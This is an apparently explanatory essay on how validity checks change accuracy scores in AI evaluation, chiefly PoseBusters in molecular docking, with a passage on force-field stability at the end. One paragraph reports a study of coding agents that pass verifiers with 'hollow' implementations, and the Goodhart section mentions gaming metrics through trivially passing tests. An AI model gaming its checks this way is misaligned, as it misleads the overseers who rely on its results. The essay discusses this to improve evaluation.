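# Validity checks and accuracy scores in AI evaluation

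## What does it mean to make a score depend on a validity check?

Uni-Mol, a deep-learning program that predicts how a drug-like molecule sits inside a protein, placed one molecule within 1.5 ångströms of its true position. That counts as a success under the usual rule, but the bonds in the predicted molecule were too long to be chemically plausible.

*PoseBusters* (Buttenschoen, Morris and Deane, 2023) includes this prediction among several that score well on distance but are chemically invalid. This problem is common in AI evaluation because evaluators can seldom directly measure what they want to know. A chemist wants to know whether a predicted position (a "pose") would be useful in designing a drug. A computer can instead calculate the root-mean-square deviation (RMSD), which is the typical distance between the predicted and true positions of the atoms. RMSD is a proxy metric, a measurable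 quantity that stands in for what the evaluator wants to know. The headline score, the single figure people use to report and rank the programs, is the share of poses with an RMSD of at most 2 Å, a limit that *PoseBusters* calls arbitrary but common.

A validity check tests whether an output, or the way the system reached it, meets a stated constraint. It is separate from the accuracy metric. PoseBusters, for example, is a suite of such checks for docked molecules. A gate is a scoring rule that gives no credit to an output that fails the check, however accurate the output is. An evaluator can instead report the validity rate beside the accuracy, or average the two, and the same system can look quite different depending on this choice.

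### The gated score and its bounds

For each output, let C = 1 if the output is accurate and C = 0 if it is not, and let V = 1 if it is valid and V = 0 if it is not. Write E[ ] for the average over all outputs in the test. Accuracy is then E[C] and the validity rate is E[V]. The product CV equals 1 only when both factors do, so the gated score, the share of all outputs that are both accurate and valid, is E[CV]. One further quantity is useful: 1 − E[CV]/E[C] is the share of invalid outputs among those that the accuracy metric alone would credit. (V stands for the property itself. Real checks sometimes reject sound outputs and pass unsound ones, so a measured V is an estimate.)

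Readers cannot work out the gated score from accuracy and validity reported separately. Suppose that a system produces 100 outputs, of which 70 are accurate and 50 are valid. The number that are both accurate and valid could be anywhere from 20 to 50. It cannot be higher than 50 because only 50 outputs are valid, and it cannot be lower than 20 because only 30 outputs are inaccurate, so at least 20 of the valid ones must be accurate.

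| How the two properties overlap | Accurate and valid | Accurate, invalid | Inaccurate, valid | Neither | Invalid share of credited outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As little as possible | 20 | 50 | 30 | 0 | 71% |
| Independently | 35 | 35 | 15 | 15 | 50% |
| As much as possible | 50 | 20 | 0 | 30 | 29% |

In general, with accuracy a = E[C] and validity rate v = E[V],

max(0, a + v − 1) ≤ E[CV] ≤ min(a, v).

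The lower bound follows from the counting argument above. Outputs that fail on at least one property make up at most (1 − a) + (1 − v) of the total, and the rest pass on both. The upper bound holds because the outputs with both properties are a subset of the outputs with each one. These bounds are called the Fréchet inequalities, and they can't be tightened without more information about how the properties overlap. Multiplying the two rates, which gives 35% here, assumes that accuracy and validity are independent. That is a strong assumption, because easy items will often yield outputs that are both accurate and valid, while hard items will often yield outputs that are neither.

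The distance between the bounds is the smallest of the four numbers a, v, 1 − a and 1 − v. The uncertainty is therefore greatest when both rates are near one half, and almost zero when either is near 0 or 1. A system with 70% accuracy and 98% validity must have a gated score between 68% and 70%, so a gate would hardly change what a reader learns about it. At 70% accuracy and 50% validity, two systems could have the same two rates while one had two and a half times the gated score of the other. Evaluators can easily remove this uncertainty by publishing the joint share or the results for each output.

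### Four meanings of "validity"

The letter V conceals a good deal, because people who write about evaluation use "validity" for at least four things.

A prediction is physically valid if it is consistent with physical and chemical constraints. DiffDock, another docking program that Buttenschoen and colleagues tested, produced a pose 1.6 Å from the true one, but with atoms of the molecule and the protein occupying the same space. A checker can detect this kind of collision from the predicted molecule and the protein, without knowing the right answer.

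Validity can also refer to reasoning. Strictly, an argument is logically valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, but in practice evaluators often ask the looser question of whether the written steps support the answer. GSM8K is a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) made up of grade-school word problems. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) explains that it is supposed to capture multi-step mathematical reasoning, but its scoring rule requires only an exact match with the reference answer. A pupil who reduces 16/64 to 1/4 by wrongly striking out the two sixes would get full marks under such a rule. Of the 445 language-model benchmarks the paper reviewed, 81.3% used exact matching at least in part and 40.7% used nothing else.

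Validity can also refer to how the system reached its result, and whether it followed the rules of the task. A software agent, meaning a language model that writes and runs code on its own, typically earns credit when an automatic verifier accepts its work. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) describes a category of 2,243 agent runs with "hollow" implementations, which satisfy the verifier without doing what it was supposed to confirm. The fault is in how the agent passed, even if the code doesn't violate physics or contain a false inference. Whether it counts as a breach depends on what the task allowed, which task descriptions do not always spell out.

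Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. Bean and colleagues give the example of a benchmark that reuses questions from AIME, a mathematics competition that doesn't allow calculators. The questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers, which language models struggle with. A model could answer every question correctly, with sound reasoning and without cheating, and the claim "this model is good at mathematics" could still be too broad.

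Construct validity therefore differs from the other senses of validity in that a single answer cannot have it. A gate needs a value of V for each pose, derivation or agent's run, so it cannot be built from construct validity. A gate can still affect construct validity, however. If a benchmark claims to measure reasoning, checking the reasoning brings the score closer to that claim, while a badly chosen check moves it further away. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed required a structured output format, which can itself be hard for models, and they warn that such side requirements confound the measurement. A gate that gave zero to every answer with a misplaced bracket would partly measure how well models format their answers.

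### Conjunctive and compensatory scoring

Educational testing had to combine separate requirements long before AI evaluation did, and it has standard terms for the ways to do so. Zieky and Perie's *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement*, a guide from the testing organisation ETS, distinguishes conjunctive scoring, in which a candidate must pass every part, from compensatory scoring, in which strength in one part can offset weakness in another. In their example, the pass marks are 26 in geometry and 30 in algebra. A student who scores 20 in geometry and 36 in algebra fails under the conjunctive rule but passes under the compensatory rule, because her total of 56 equals the sum of the two pass marks.

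On their account, the right rule depends on whether strength in one part should make up for weakness in another. In a test of English for learners, excellent reading should not make up for an inability to speak. In many academic subjects, this kind of compensation makes sense because people are not equally good at everything. Medical educators also cite patient safety as a reason for requiring a pass in every part.

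A gate applies conjunctive scoring to each output, so an output gets credit only if it is both accurate and valid. Compensatory scoring would instead use an average such as (C + V)/2, which gives half credit to an accurate pose with impossible bonds. The system with 70% accuracy and 50% validity would average 60% however much its accurate and valid outputs overlap, so the average adds no information to the two separate rates. A gate also differs from requiring a system to reach minimum rates overall, such as 60% accuracy and 40% validity. The example system would meet both minimums even if only 20 of its 100 outputs were both accurate and valid.

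The standard objection to conjunctive rules is that they make pass-or-fail decisions less reliable, meaning that a repeat of the test would more often reverse them. Zieky and Perie explain that longer sets of questions give steadier scores than shorter ones, and that when a candidate has to pass each part separately, the least reliable part controls the outcome. In *The reliability of the pass/fail decision for assessments comprised of multiple components*, Möltner, Tımbıl and Jünger (2015) measured reliability for 147 medical students in Heidelberg who had to pass two written examinations and a practical one. Each examination had a reliability above 0.75, but they estimated the consistency of the combined decision at only 0.47 on Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance and reaches 1 when agreement is complete. The rarity of failures partly explains this low figure,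 because only seven students failed any component and kappa tends to be low when failures are so rare. It was also low for each of the three examinations on its own.

Onishi and colleagues (2018) found a larger difference in reliability in a Japanese certification examination for family doctors with 251 candidates. Reliability was 0.33 when candidates had to pass all four components and 0.86 when the components could compensate for one another. This difference is not a clean measure of how much the conjunctive rule lowers reliability, because the lower figure describes the consistency of a pass-or-fail decision and the higher one describes the dependability of a combined score.

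The effect of a conjunctive rule also depends on how strict it is. *Development and validation of a simulation-based assessment of operative competence* reports that nine of 13 surgical trainees passed under a compensatory rule and nine under a conjunctive one, which required the overall pass mark plus a pass in at least half of the eight stations. Only one trainee passed all eight. Other examinations combine the two kinds of rule. Onishi and colleagues describe a US licensing test of clinical skills in which candidates had to pass three parts separately, but within one part the marks for physical examination and written diagnosis could offset each other. An AI benchmark could likewise require a pass on the few constraints that good results elsewhere should never offset, and average the scores on the rest.

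I think the reliability objection applies less to AI evaluation than it first appears to, because a benchmark averages over hundreds of outputs instead of scoring a student's single attempt.

The check's random mistakes largely cancel in the gated score, E[CV], whereas a candidate can fail an exam because of one unlucky mark. Systematic mistakes do not cancel, so a check that wrongly rejects one valid output in twenty lowers the gated score by a twentieth, no matter how many outputs the benchmark contains.

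### Why optimisation separates a proxy from its target

A validity check would matter little if accurate outputs were nearly always valid, as they may well be for a system that nobody has tuned to the metric. Problems start when developers optimise for the metric. Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975, writing about monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces the familiar modern version, that a measure loses its value once people aim at it, to Keith Hoskin and Marilyn Strathern.

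*Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. The regressional mechanism needs only an imperfect correlation between the proxy and the goal. A basketball coach who drafts players on height alone will get tall players, some of whom play badly, because selecting hard on a proxy also selects for the difference between the proxy and the goal. In the extremal case, optimisation pushes into a region where the correlation no longer holds. In the causal case, someone produces the symptom without the cause. For example, unit tests correlate with good code because careful programmers write them, but writing trivially passing tests doesn't make a model careful. In the adversarial case, an agent with its own aims exploits the metric.

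A small calculation in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) shows how true reward typically changes as a proxy is optimised. It uses no language model, only five possible outputs, each with a true reward (what the designer cares about) and a proxy reward (what is optimised). Under a proxy that overrates two rare, poor outputs, the average true reward rises from about 0.31 to about 0.67, then falls to about 0.40. Under another proxy, whose largest error favours an output that is already common, the true reward declines from the start. Early improvement therefore doesn't guarantee that further optimisation will help. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes the same rise and fall in experiments from 2023, where a fixed "gold" model stood in for human judges. Its reward first rose as training moved the optimised model away from its starting point,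 then declined.

Goodhart's law does not always hold. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the effect of optimising a measure depends on the tail of the discrepancy between the measure and the goal, that is, on how often very large errors occur. The law is more likely to hold when the tail is long. They distinguish a weak form of the law, in which optimising the measure further does not help the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal.

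On this account, a gate replaces the proxy C with the proxy CV, which removes credit from one set of outputs on which the measure and the goal disagree badly. But CV is also a proxy. PoseBusters accepts a bond up to 25% longer than its reference upper limit, so a program optimised against the suite could learn to produce bonds just under that threshold. The verifier that accepted the hollow implementations was also meant to establish that the code worked.

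## What did a physical validity test change in molecular docking?

Docking researchers have used PoseBusters as a pass/fail test of physical validity since 2023, long enough to see how it changed the ranking of programs and how the programs changed once developers began trying to pass it.

A docking program takes the structures of a protein and a small molecule, called the ligand, and predicts the ligand's pose, meaning its position and shape when bound to the protein. Chemists use predicted poses to pick candidates from large libraries of molecules, or study a single pose to judge whether a molecule could become a drug. To test a program, researchers usually take the crystal structure of a complex (a protein with its ligand), remove the ligand, have the program put it back, and apply the 2 Å limit on RMSD to the result.

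### Why an average distance misses a broken molecule

For a ligand with N non-hydrogen atoms, at predicted positions xᵢ and true positions yᵢ,

RMSD = √[ (1/N) Σ |xᵢ − yᵢ|² ].

Suppose that N = 25 and a program places every atom exactly right except for a carbon at one end, which it puts 1 Å too far out along its bond. A carbon–carbon bond is about 1.5 Å long, and this one is about 2.5 Å, which is too long to be a bond. The RMSD is √(1/25) = 0.2 Å, a tenth of the limit. The program could misplace that atom by up to 10 Å and still stay within the limit.

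The same averaging hides chirality errors. Four different groups attached to a carbon atom can be arranged in two ways that are mirror images of each other. The two arrangements are different compounds and may act differently in the body. If a program swaps two single-atom groups that lie 2.5 Å apart, it has predicted the wrong compound, but the RMSD rises only to about 0.7 Å.

RMSD also doesn't detect collisions with the protein, because its formula contains no protein atoms. If a program shifts the whole ligand 1 Å towards the wall of the binding pocket, the RMSD is 1 Å. But a ligand carbon that was 3.5 Å from a protein carbon, a normal distance for two atoms that touch without bonding, may now be only 2.5 Å away.

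Older docking programs rarely make these errors. Buttenschoen and colleagues explain that these programs typically let the ligand turn only around its rotatable bonds, which keeps its bond lengths fixed, and penalise poses that collide with the protein. Some deep-learning programs had no such constraints. Buttenschoen and colleagues tested five deep-learning programs whose developers had all claimed, based on RMSD alone, that they outperformed the older ones.

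### What PoseBusters tests

PoseBusters has three groups of tests. The first checks that the program has returned the molecule it was given, the second checks the shape of that molecule, and the third checks how it fits with its surroundings. A pose is PB-valid only if it passes every test. The table gives representative limits.

| Group | Property | A pose passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | Identity | its formula, bonds and stereochemistry match the true molecule |
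| Shape of the ligand | Bond lengths and angles | they lie between 0.75 of the lower and 1.25 of the upper reference limit |
| Shape of the ligand | Aromatic rings | every ring atom is within 0.25 Å of a shared plane |
| Shape of the ligand | Energy ratio | its energy is at most 100 times the average of 50 generated shapes of the same molecule |
| Fit with the protein | Closest distance | every pair of atoms is further apart than 0.75 of the sum of their van der Waals radii |
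| Fit with the protein | Volume overlap | less than 7.5% of the ligand's volume lies inside the protein |

An atom's van der Waals radius is roughly its size as measured by how close unbonded atoms come to it. For carbon it is about 1.7 Å, so the closest-distance test sets the minimum distance between two carbons at about 2.55 Å, and the shifted ligand above would fail. The stretched bond and the swapped groups would also fail. PoseBusters' documentation page *Checks* illustrates other failures, including a molecule threaded through itself and rings twisted into a shape whose energy is too high.

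Buttenschoen and colleagues set these limits so that nearly all real crystal structures pass. At the 25% tolerance for bond lengths and angles, only one ligand fails across the two sets of complexes they used. The clearest example is the energy ratio, which they limited to 100, a value that rejects one structure in each set. Earlier work by Wills and colleagues had used a ratio of 7, the value at which 95% of the crystal ligands in a large database count as plausible.

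The tests are lenient because crystal structures themselves contain errors and awkward contacts. An earlier study that Buttenschoen and colleagues cite found clashes in 81 of 305 complexes selected for their quality. A stricter suite would therefore fail some poses that reproduce the experiment exactly. But a ligand with 50 times the typical energy still passes, so PB-valid rules out plainly broken poses but doesn't establish that a pose is physically realistic.

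### The 2023 comparison

Buttenschoen and colleagues ran five deep-learning programs and two established ones, Gold and AutoDock Vina, on two sets of complexes. The first was the Astex Diverse set, a common docking benchmark of 85 hand-picked complexes, published in 2007.

| Program | Kind | RMSD within 2 Å | Also PB-valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffDock | deep learning | 72% | 47% |
| Gold | classical | 67% | 64% |
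| TankBind | deep learning | 59% | 5.9% |
| AutoDock Vina | classical | 58% | 56% |
| Uni-Mol | deep learning | 45% | 12% |

On distance alone, DiffDock came first and TankBind was level with Vina. When poses also had to pass the validity test, Gold and Vina took the top two places, and only five of TankBind's 50 accurate poses passed. About a third of DiffDock's accurate poses were invalid, compared with roughly one in twenty of Gold's. The size of the gaps matters because the set is small. DiffDock led Gold by about four complexes before the validity test and trailed it by about 14 afterward.

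TankBind often got stereochemistry wrong, Uni-Mol got bond lengths wrong and EquiBind put ligands into the protein. The two classical programs also produced a few clashes, but they lost little under the validity test, which suggests why researchers had been content with RMSD for so long. RMSD was a reasonable measure until researchers began comparing programs that could distort a molecule's structure, which the earlier programs could hardly do.

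The second set consisted of 308 complexes released from 2021 onwards. The deep-learning programs had trained on many of the Astex complexes but on none of these. Vina and Gold already led on distance alone, so the validity test did not reverse the ranking. Counting only valid poses, Vina succeeded on 58% of the complexes, Gold on 55%, and DiffDock, the best of the deep-learning programs, on 12%. For proteins whose sequences were less than 30% identical to any in the main training database, the deep-learning programs produced almost no poses that were both accurate and valid.

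The study found two separate faults in the deep-learning programs, and an evaluator could have found either without the other. Validity checks on the familiar complexes showed that the programs produced physically invalid poses. Their failure to generalise to new complexes was visible from RMSD alone.

The comparison somewhat favored Gold and Vina, which searched a region around the ligand's true position, whereas DiffDock had to search the whole protein. Buttenschoen and colleagues widened the region for the classical programs, which reduced this advantage but could not remove it. Vina's scoring function was also fitted to data that included most of the Astex complexes. Neither point explains TankBind's fall from 59% to 5.9%, because both figures are for TankBind alone.

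### What energy minimisation repaired

Energy minimisation, also called relaxation, can repair a pose with slightly stretched bonds. It moves the atoms step by step towards lower energy until the energy stops falling. The energy is calculated with a force field, a set of formulas that gives the energy of an arrangement of atoms. Stretched bonds and overlapping atoms raise that energy.

Buttenschoen and colleagues ran energy minimisation on every pose for the 308 new complexes, holding the protein still and letting only the ligand move. The number of valid poses rose considerably for four of the five deep-learning programs and did not rise for Gold or Vina. One Uni-Mol pose, 2.0 Å from the true pose, had bent rings and an overlong bond. Minimisation flattened the rings and shortened the bond, and the resulting pose was only 1.1 Å from the true one and passed every test. But DiffDock still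 did worse than both classical programs, because minimisation makes only small, local changes to a pose and most of DiffDock's poses were in the wrong place.

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PoseX*, repeated the exercise with 23 programs, most of them newer. Their 718 tests of the usual kind, in which a ligand goes back into its own crystal structure, give these success rates:

| Program | Within 2 Å | Also PB-valid | Also PB-valid, after relaxation |
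|---|---|---|---|
| SurfDock | 77.1% | 41.7% | 73.7% |
| Uni-Mol Docking V2 | 73.7% | 60.6% | 59.2% |
| GNINA | 64.6% | 60.5% | 61.8% |
| AlphaFold 3 | 60.6% | 45.3% | 51.6% |

SurfDock and the second version of Uni-Mol Docking are deep-learning programs, and Jiang and colleagues class GNINA as physics-based. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 is one of the newer "co-folding" models, which predict the structure of the protein and ligand together instead of starting from a known protein structure.

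Nearly half of SurfDock's poses were too close to the protein, and relaxation fixed most of these collisions by moving the atoms slightly. Many of Uni-Mol Docking V2's failures were chirality errors, which relaxation did not fix. To change one mirror-image arrangement into the other, a group would have to pass through its neighbours or break a bond. Either would first raise the energy, and a minimiser only makes changes that lower it. AlphaFold 3 and most of the other co-folding models gained little from relaxation for the same reason.

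SurfDock's rank therefore depends on when the evaluator checks validity. It is first on distance alone, far behind GNINA if the check comes before relaxation, and first again if the check comes afterwards. Jiang and colleagues conclude that AI methods consistently outperform physics-based ones. Their data support this for SurfDock with relaxation, but on unrelaxed poses the best AI program and GNINA were level once validity counted. The success rates they quote in their discussion, such as 78.0% for SurfDock, are for distance alone. A later section discusses whether a fault that a user can repair in seconds should lower the headline score.

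They also ran 1,312 harder tests, known as cross-docking, in which the program must fit a ligand into a structure that the protein adopted with a different ligand. This is closer to real drug design, because a chemist with a new molecule has no crystal structure of it bound to the protein. On raw poses, SurfDock again scored highest on distance alone, with 76.0%, but fell to 37.1% when poses also had to pass the validity test. Boltz-1x, an open co-folding model, went from 64.8% to 61.4%, the highest score with the validity test included.

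### Have newer models solved the problem?

By 2025, some developers could report that the physical validity test hardly changed their results. *Pearl* (Dobles, Jovic and colleagues, 2025) describes a co-folding model built at Genesis Molecular AI and tested on 702 recent structures from the Runs N' Poses benchmark. Pearl's success rate was 85.9% on distance alone and 85.2% when poses also had to pass the validity test. The researchers conclude that it generates "almost exclusively physically plausible poses".

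These figures are for the best of five poses. The model generates several poses for each complex, and the scorer, who knows the right answer, counts a success if any of five meets the criterion. With a single pose picked at random, the results look different:

| Model | One pose, within 2 Å | Also PB-valid | Best of five, within 2 Å | Also PB-valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearl | 79.0% | 67.9% | 85.9% | 85.2% |
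| AlphaFold 3 | 77.6% | 61.1% | 83.6% | 74.4% |
| Boltz-1x | 71.7% | 69.9% | 75.6% | 74.3% |
| Boltz-1 | 70.8% | 39.9% | 76.5% | 58.4% |

About one in seven of Pearl's accurate single poses was invalid. If such faults occurred independently, five accurate poses for the same complex would all be invalid less than once in 10,000 cases, so a best-of-five score would hide nearly all of them. Requiring validity also turns Pearl's seven-point lead over Boltz-1x on single poses into a two-point deficit, which is within the margin of error.

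Which of the two figures is fairer depends on how well a user can choose among the poses. A chemist can run PoseBusters on five poses and discard the invalid ones without knowing the right answer, so the single-pose figures overstate how much an invalid pose matters to her. She has no similar way to pick out the accurate poses. Dobles and colleagues found that choosing a model's most confident pose was no better than choosing one at random, for Pearl and every other model they compared.

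The validity check made more difference on unfamiliar targets. Dobles and colleagues also used 111 structures from their company's drug programmes, which outsiders cannot verify because the structures are unpublished. On single poses, adding the check lowered Pearl's score from 63.2% to 40.2%, Boltz-2's from 59.3% to 29.2%, and Boltz-1x's from 33.1% to 28.6%. Boltz-2 is a successor to Boltz-1 and had trained on more recent data. It scored nearly twice as high as Boltz-1x without the check, but about the same with it.

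Validity has since improved further, though only some models almost always pass. *Few-step Cofolding with All-Atom Flow Maps* (Scarpellini, Shprints and colleagues, 2026) compared models on 196 structures from after 2023. Among single poses, 96.7% were valid for a newer development version of Pearl, 93.7% for Boltz-1x, 67.9% for Boltz-2 and 66.3% for AlphaFold 3. Some of the researchers work at Genesis, which makes Pearl.

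### Steering a model towards the checks

Boltz-1x is Boltz-1 with one addition, a method that steers it towards physically valid structures. Both are diffusion models, which start from atoms in random positions and remove the randomness over a series of steps, 200 in the standard setting. At any step the model can estimate the finished structure. According to Scarpellini and colleagues, Boltz-1x runs several candidates side by side and scores each estimated structure with formulas, called potentials, that penalise clashes and bad geometry. It then continues mainly from the candidates that score well. The computation required grows in proportion to both the number of steps and the number of candidates.

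The table above shows the effect of steering. Boltz-1 and Boltz-1x have nearly the same accuracy on single poses, 70.8% and 71.7%. When poses must also pass the validity check, Boltz-1 drops to 39.9% and Boltz-1x only to 69.9%. Steering left the ligands in about the same places and removed nearly all the physical faults. It also handles chirality, which relaxation cannot, because it acts while the structure is still forming.

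The potentials target mostly the same faults that PoseBusters checks for, so steering with them optimises poses towards the check. Faults remain where the potentials have gaps. Scarpellini and colleagues steered their own faster version of Boltz-1 with the same potentials and found that both models often failed to keep certain double bonds flat, which they attribute to the design of the potentials. Some of the other failures are false rejections. PoseBusters can wrongly report a clash between a ligand and the metal ion it binds, because it judges the distance by the radii of neutral atoms, and a charged ion can sit closer.

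Developers can also steer a model towards something other than validity. *Steered Not Stirred* (Sargood, Gallup and colleagues, 2026) fitted a combination of five quickly computed scores to laboratory measurements of how strongly ligands bind, then used it to steer the faster version of Boltz-1. On 186 complexes from after 2023, this lowered the share of valid poses from 98.3% to 91.8% compared with steering by the physical potentials alone, but raised the share that were both accurate and valid from 61.8% to 64.5%.

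This is possible because, with both methods, every accurate pose was valid, so all the invalid poses were inaccurate. By the earlier bounds, 64.5% accuracy and 91.8% validity allow a gated score between 56.3% and 64.5%, and the actual score was 64.5%. An evaluator who looked only at the validity rate would have called the new method worse. However, the gain in accuracy is small, about five complexes, and could shrink in a larger test.

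The lower validity rate may help a user, because a chemist can detect and discard a wrong pose that is also invalid, while a wrong pose with perfect geometry looks just like a right one. With the physical potentials alone, 63% of valid poses were accurate (61.8 of every 98.3). With the new method, 70% were (64.5 of every 91.8).

The same calculation on the 196 structures of Scarpellini and colleagues gives a similar picture:

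| Model | PB-valid | Accurate and PB-valid | Accurate share of valid poses |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 | 66.3% | 53.5% | 81% |
| Boltz-2 | 67.9% | 50.1% | 74% |
| Pearl (2026 version) | 96.7% | 67.8% | 70% |
| Boltz-1x | 93.7% | 62.2% | 66% |

Boltz-1x produces more good poses than AlphaFold 3, and the gated score rightly ranks it higher. But a pass is weaker evidence that a pose is right when the pose comes from Boltz-1x. The two models differ in training as well as in steering, so the comparison is only suggestive. Part of the effect is arithmetic, though, because when 98% of a model's poses pass a test, passing can hardly distinguish the right ones from the wrong ones. PoseBusters was a demanding test of the programs of 2023 because nobody had built them to pass it.

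### What a passing pose leaves untested

A model can place a ligand with sound bonds and no collisions because its training data included a similar pocket. Jiang and colleagues split their cross-docking results by how closely each pocket resembled those in structures released before 2022. Boltz-1x, the model that passed PoseBusters most reliably, had an average RMSD of 2.28 Å on similar pockets and 5.34 Å on dissimilar ones. Glide, a commercial physics-based program, did no worse on dissimilar pockets, averaging 3.47 Å compared with 3.96 Å on similar ones. Only 13 proteins fell in the dissimilar group, so the exact figures are uncertain, but most of the AI models did much worse on it. The 2023 study had found the same weakness on new proteins.

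In an example from Dobles and colleagues, Pearl and Boltz-2 both placed an inhibitor of the SARS-CoV-2 main protease, an enzyme the virus needs to reproduce, in the wrong part of the binding site. The training data included other inhibitors in that part of the site but none in the correct part.

A more direct test of whether a model has learned physics is to change the physics and see whether the prediction changes accordingly. The review *The physical foundation beneath protein generative modeling* (Lu and Huang, 2026) reports such an experiment with ATP, the molecule cells use to carry energy. ATP has a strong negative charge, and proteins that bind it usually hold it with positively charged groups. The experimenters reversed charges in the protein, which should have driven the ATP away, but the predicted pose did not move and the model's confidence did not fall substantially.

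The suite could not have detected this, because its tests of the fit between ligand and protein measure distances and overlapping volumes but not charge. Two neighboring negative groups pass as long as they are far enough apart.

Lu and Huang point out that developers often train structure predictors only on pairs that bind, so the confidence score presupposes that the interaction is real. If a model must place the ATP somewhere, the usual pocket may be a reasonable choice even when binding there has become unlikely. This justifies the unchanged pose better than the unchanged confidence, which could mislead a user who treats high confidence as evidence of binding. Hasyim (2026), in *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?*, cites further work in which models kept memorised poses after mutations that should have disrupted the pocket.

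Hasyim's own experiments concern another property that no test of a single pose can measure, which is how often a protein takes each of its several shapes. These frequencies affect which drugs can bind. At room temperature, a tenfold error in the ratio between two shapes corresponds to an energy error of about 1.4 kilocalories per mole, the same as a tenfold error in binding strength. A model could generate only valid structures and still produce them in the wrong proportions.

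Measuring those proportions is difficult because a shape with probability p takes about 1/p random draws to appear. Hasyim's method starts from an existing prediction, alters the random noise from some step onwards and generates a new structure. It accepts or rejects that structure using a rule that favours rare shapes, then corrects for this bias to recover the model's own probabilities. The method found physically reasonable changes of shape in Boltz-2, but the model gave too much weight to crystal-like shapes close to its training data. Hasyim interprets this as a mixture of learned physics and memorisation.

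The 2 Å accuracy limit may be too loose. A ligand works through particular contacts, such as a hydrogen bond to one atom of the protein, and a pose can fall within the limit but miss them. Dobles and colleagues show a pose of the molecule inosine, 1.54 Å from the true pose, that is shifted slightly in its pocket and misses every key contact. In another pose, at 1.99 Å, a ring has flipped over and lost an important contact. PoseBusters does not test whether the expected contacts form.

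They propose a limit of 1 Å for work of this kind, which changes the results more than the validity test does. On single poses from Runs N' Poses, the validity test lowers Pearl's success rate from 79.0% to 67.9%, and the stricter limit alone lowers it to 61.8%. On the company's own structures, the test lowers Pearl's rate from 63.2% to 40.2%, and the stricter limit lowers it to 29.5%. The test lowers Boltz-1x's rate only slightly on those structures, but the stricter limit lowers it from 33.1% to 3.8%.

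## When does a physical check make an accuracy score more informative?

PoseBusters checks one pose at a time. A simulation of moving atoms depends on thousands or millions of predictions in a row, and errors too small to matter in any one of them can add up. A physical check on the whole run can detect this build-up, which an average error over separate predictions cannot show. Some researchers also propose using such a check to identify the models whose accuracy scores developers can trust.

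### Force, energy and closed paths

Chemists can calculate the forces between atoms with density functional theory (DFT), which models the electrons. The computing time grows with the cube of the number of electrons, so a system twice as large takes about eight times as long. Researchers therefore train models to reproduce DFT results in a fraction of the time. These models are called machine-learned force fields or interatomic potentials. A molecular dynamics program uses the model to calculate the force on every atom, moves the atoms forward by about a femtosecond (a millionth of a billionth of a second), and repeats. The usual accuracy score is the average difference between the model's forces and the DFT forces on structures held out of training.

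In the physics that DFT approximates, the atoms at positions r have a potential energy E(r), and the force is its negative gradient:

F = −∇E.

The force points in the direction in which the energy falls fastest, and it is stronger where the slope is steeper. If the atoms travel along any path and return to where they started, their potential energy is the same as before, so the total work done by the force is zero:

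∮ F · dr = 0.

A force with this property is called conservative. The force F = c(−y, x) on a particle in a plane is not conservative. It always pushes the particle anticlockwise around the origin. On a circle of radius R, the force has strength cR and acts along a path of length 2πR, so each anticlockwise lap adds 2πcR² of energy and each clockwise lap removes the same amount. The constant c could be too small to noticeably affect an average force error, but 1,000 anticlockwise laps would still add 1,000 times the energy of one lap. Atoms in a solid repeatedly trace small loops of this kind as they vibrate around fixed positions.

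A model can guarantee conservative forces by predicting only the energy and differentiating it to get the forces. "Direct-force" models instead predict the forces as a separate output. This saves a second pass through the network, but the predicted forces may not be the gradient of any energy.

Even exact gradients do not guarantee a stable energy, because the program moves the atoms in finite steps. Fu, Wood and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Smooth and Expressive Interatomic Potentials for Physical Property Prediction*, cite a theorem for the Verlet method, the most common way of taking these steps. For a simulation of length T with time step Δt,

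|change in total energy| ≤ CΔt² + C_N Δt^N T, for T up to Δt^(−N).

The first term does not contain T, so it describes a fluctuation that stays the same size however long the simulation runs. Halving the time step cuts this fluctuation to a quarter. The second term describes a drift that grows in proportion to the simulation's length. N is roughly how many times one can differentiate the energy without meeting a jump or an infinite slope, and C_N depends on how large those derivatives become. If Δt is 0.1 in suitable units, Δt^N is 0.01 when N = 2 and one millionth when N = 6. A smooth energy surface can therefore keep the drift negligible for a very long time, but this is not guaranteed for a surface with kinks or jumps.

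A simulation may therefore gain or lose energy because its forces aren't the gradient of an energy or because its energy surface is too rough for the time step.

### Low force error and unstable simulations

Fu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Forces are not Enough*, compared models' force errors with the results of simulations. They trained leading models on small organic molecules, liquid water, a short peptide and a lithium conductor used in battery research. They then ran simulations with each model for 50 picoseconds to 5 nanoseconds (hundreds of thousands to millions of steps). Models with lower force errors did not reliably give more stable simulations or better predictions of how the atoms in water arrange themselves.

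A force test and a simulation use different structures. The test structures come from the reference data, which resemble the training data. In a simulation, the model's small errors can move the atoms into arrangements that the training data hardly cover. The model may then predict an extreme force, which pushes the atoms further off course until the simulation breaks down. A model can have a low average error and still predict extreme forces for a few such arrangements.

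The researchers also required stability when measuring how fast water molecules diffuse. They used only runs that had stayed stable for at least 100 picoseconds, because diffusion in a simulation that has broken down is meaningless.

Most of these simulations used a thermostat, an algorithm that adds or removes energy to hold the temperature steady. Those runs could show whether a simulation stayed stable, but they did not directly test energy conservation.

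### The conservation test

Fu, Wood and colleagues, at Meta, ran that test without a thermostat, so the total energy should have stayed constant. They built a model called eSEN and trained several versions of it, changing one design choice at a time. They used each version to run 81 simulations of metals and seven of large molecules, each lasting 100 picoseconds.

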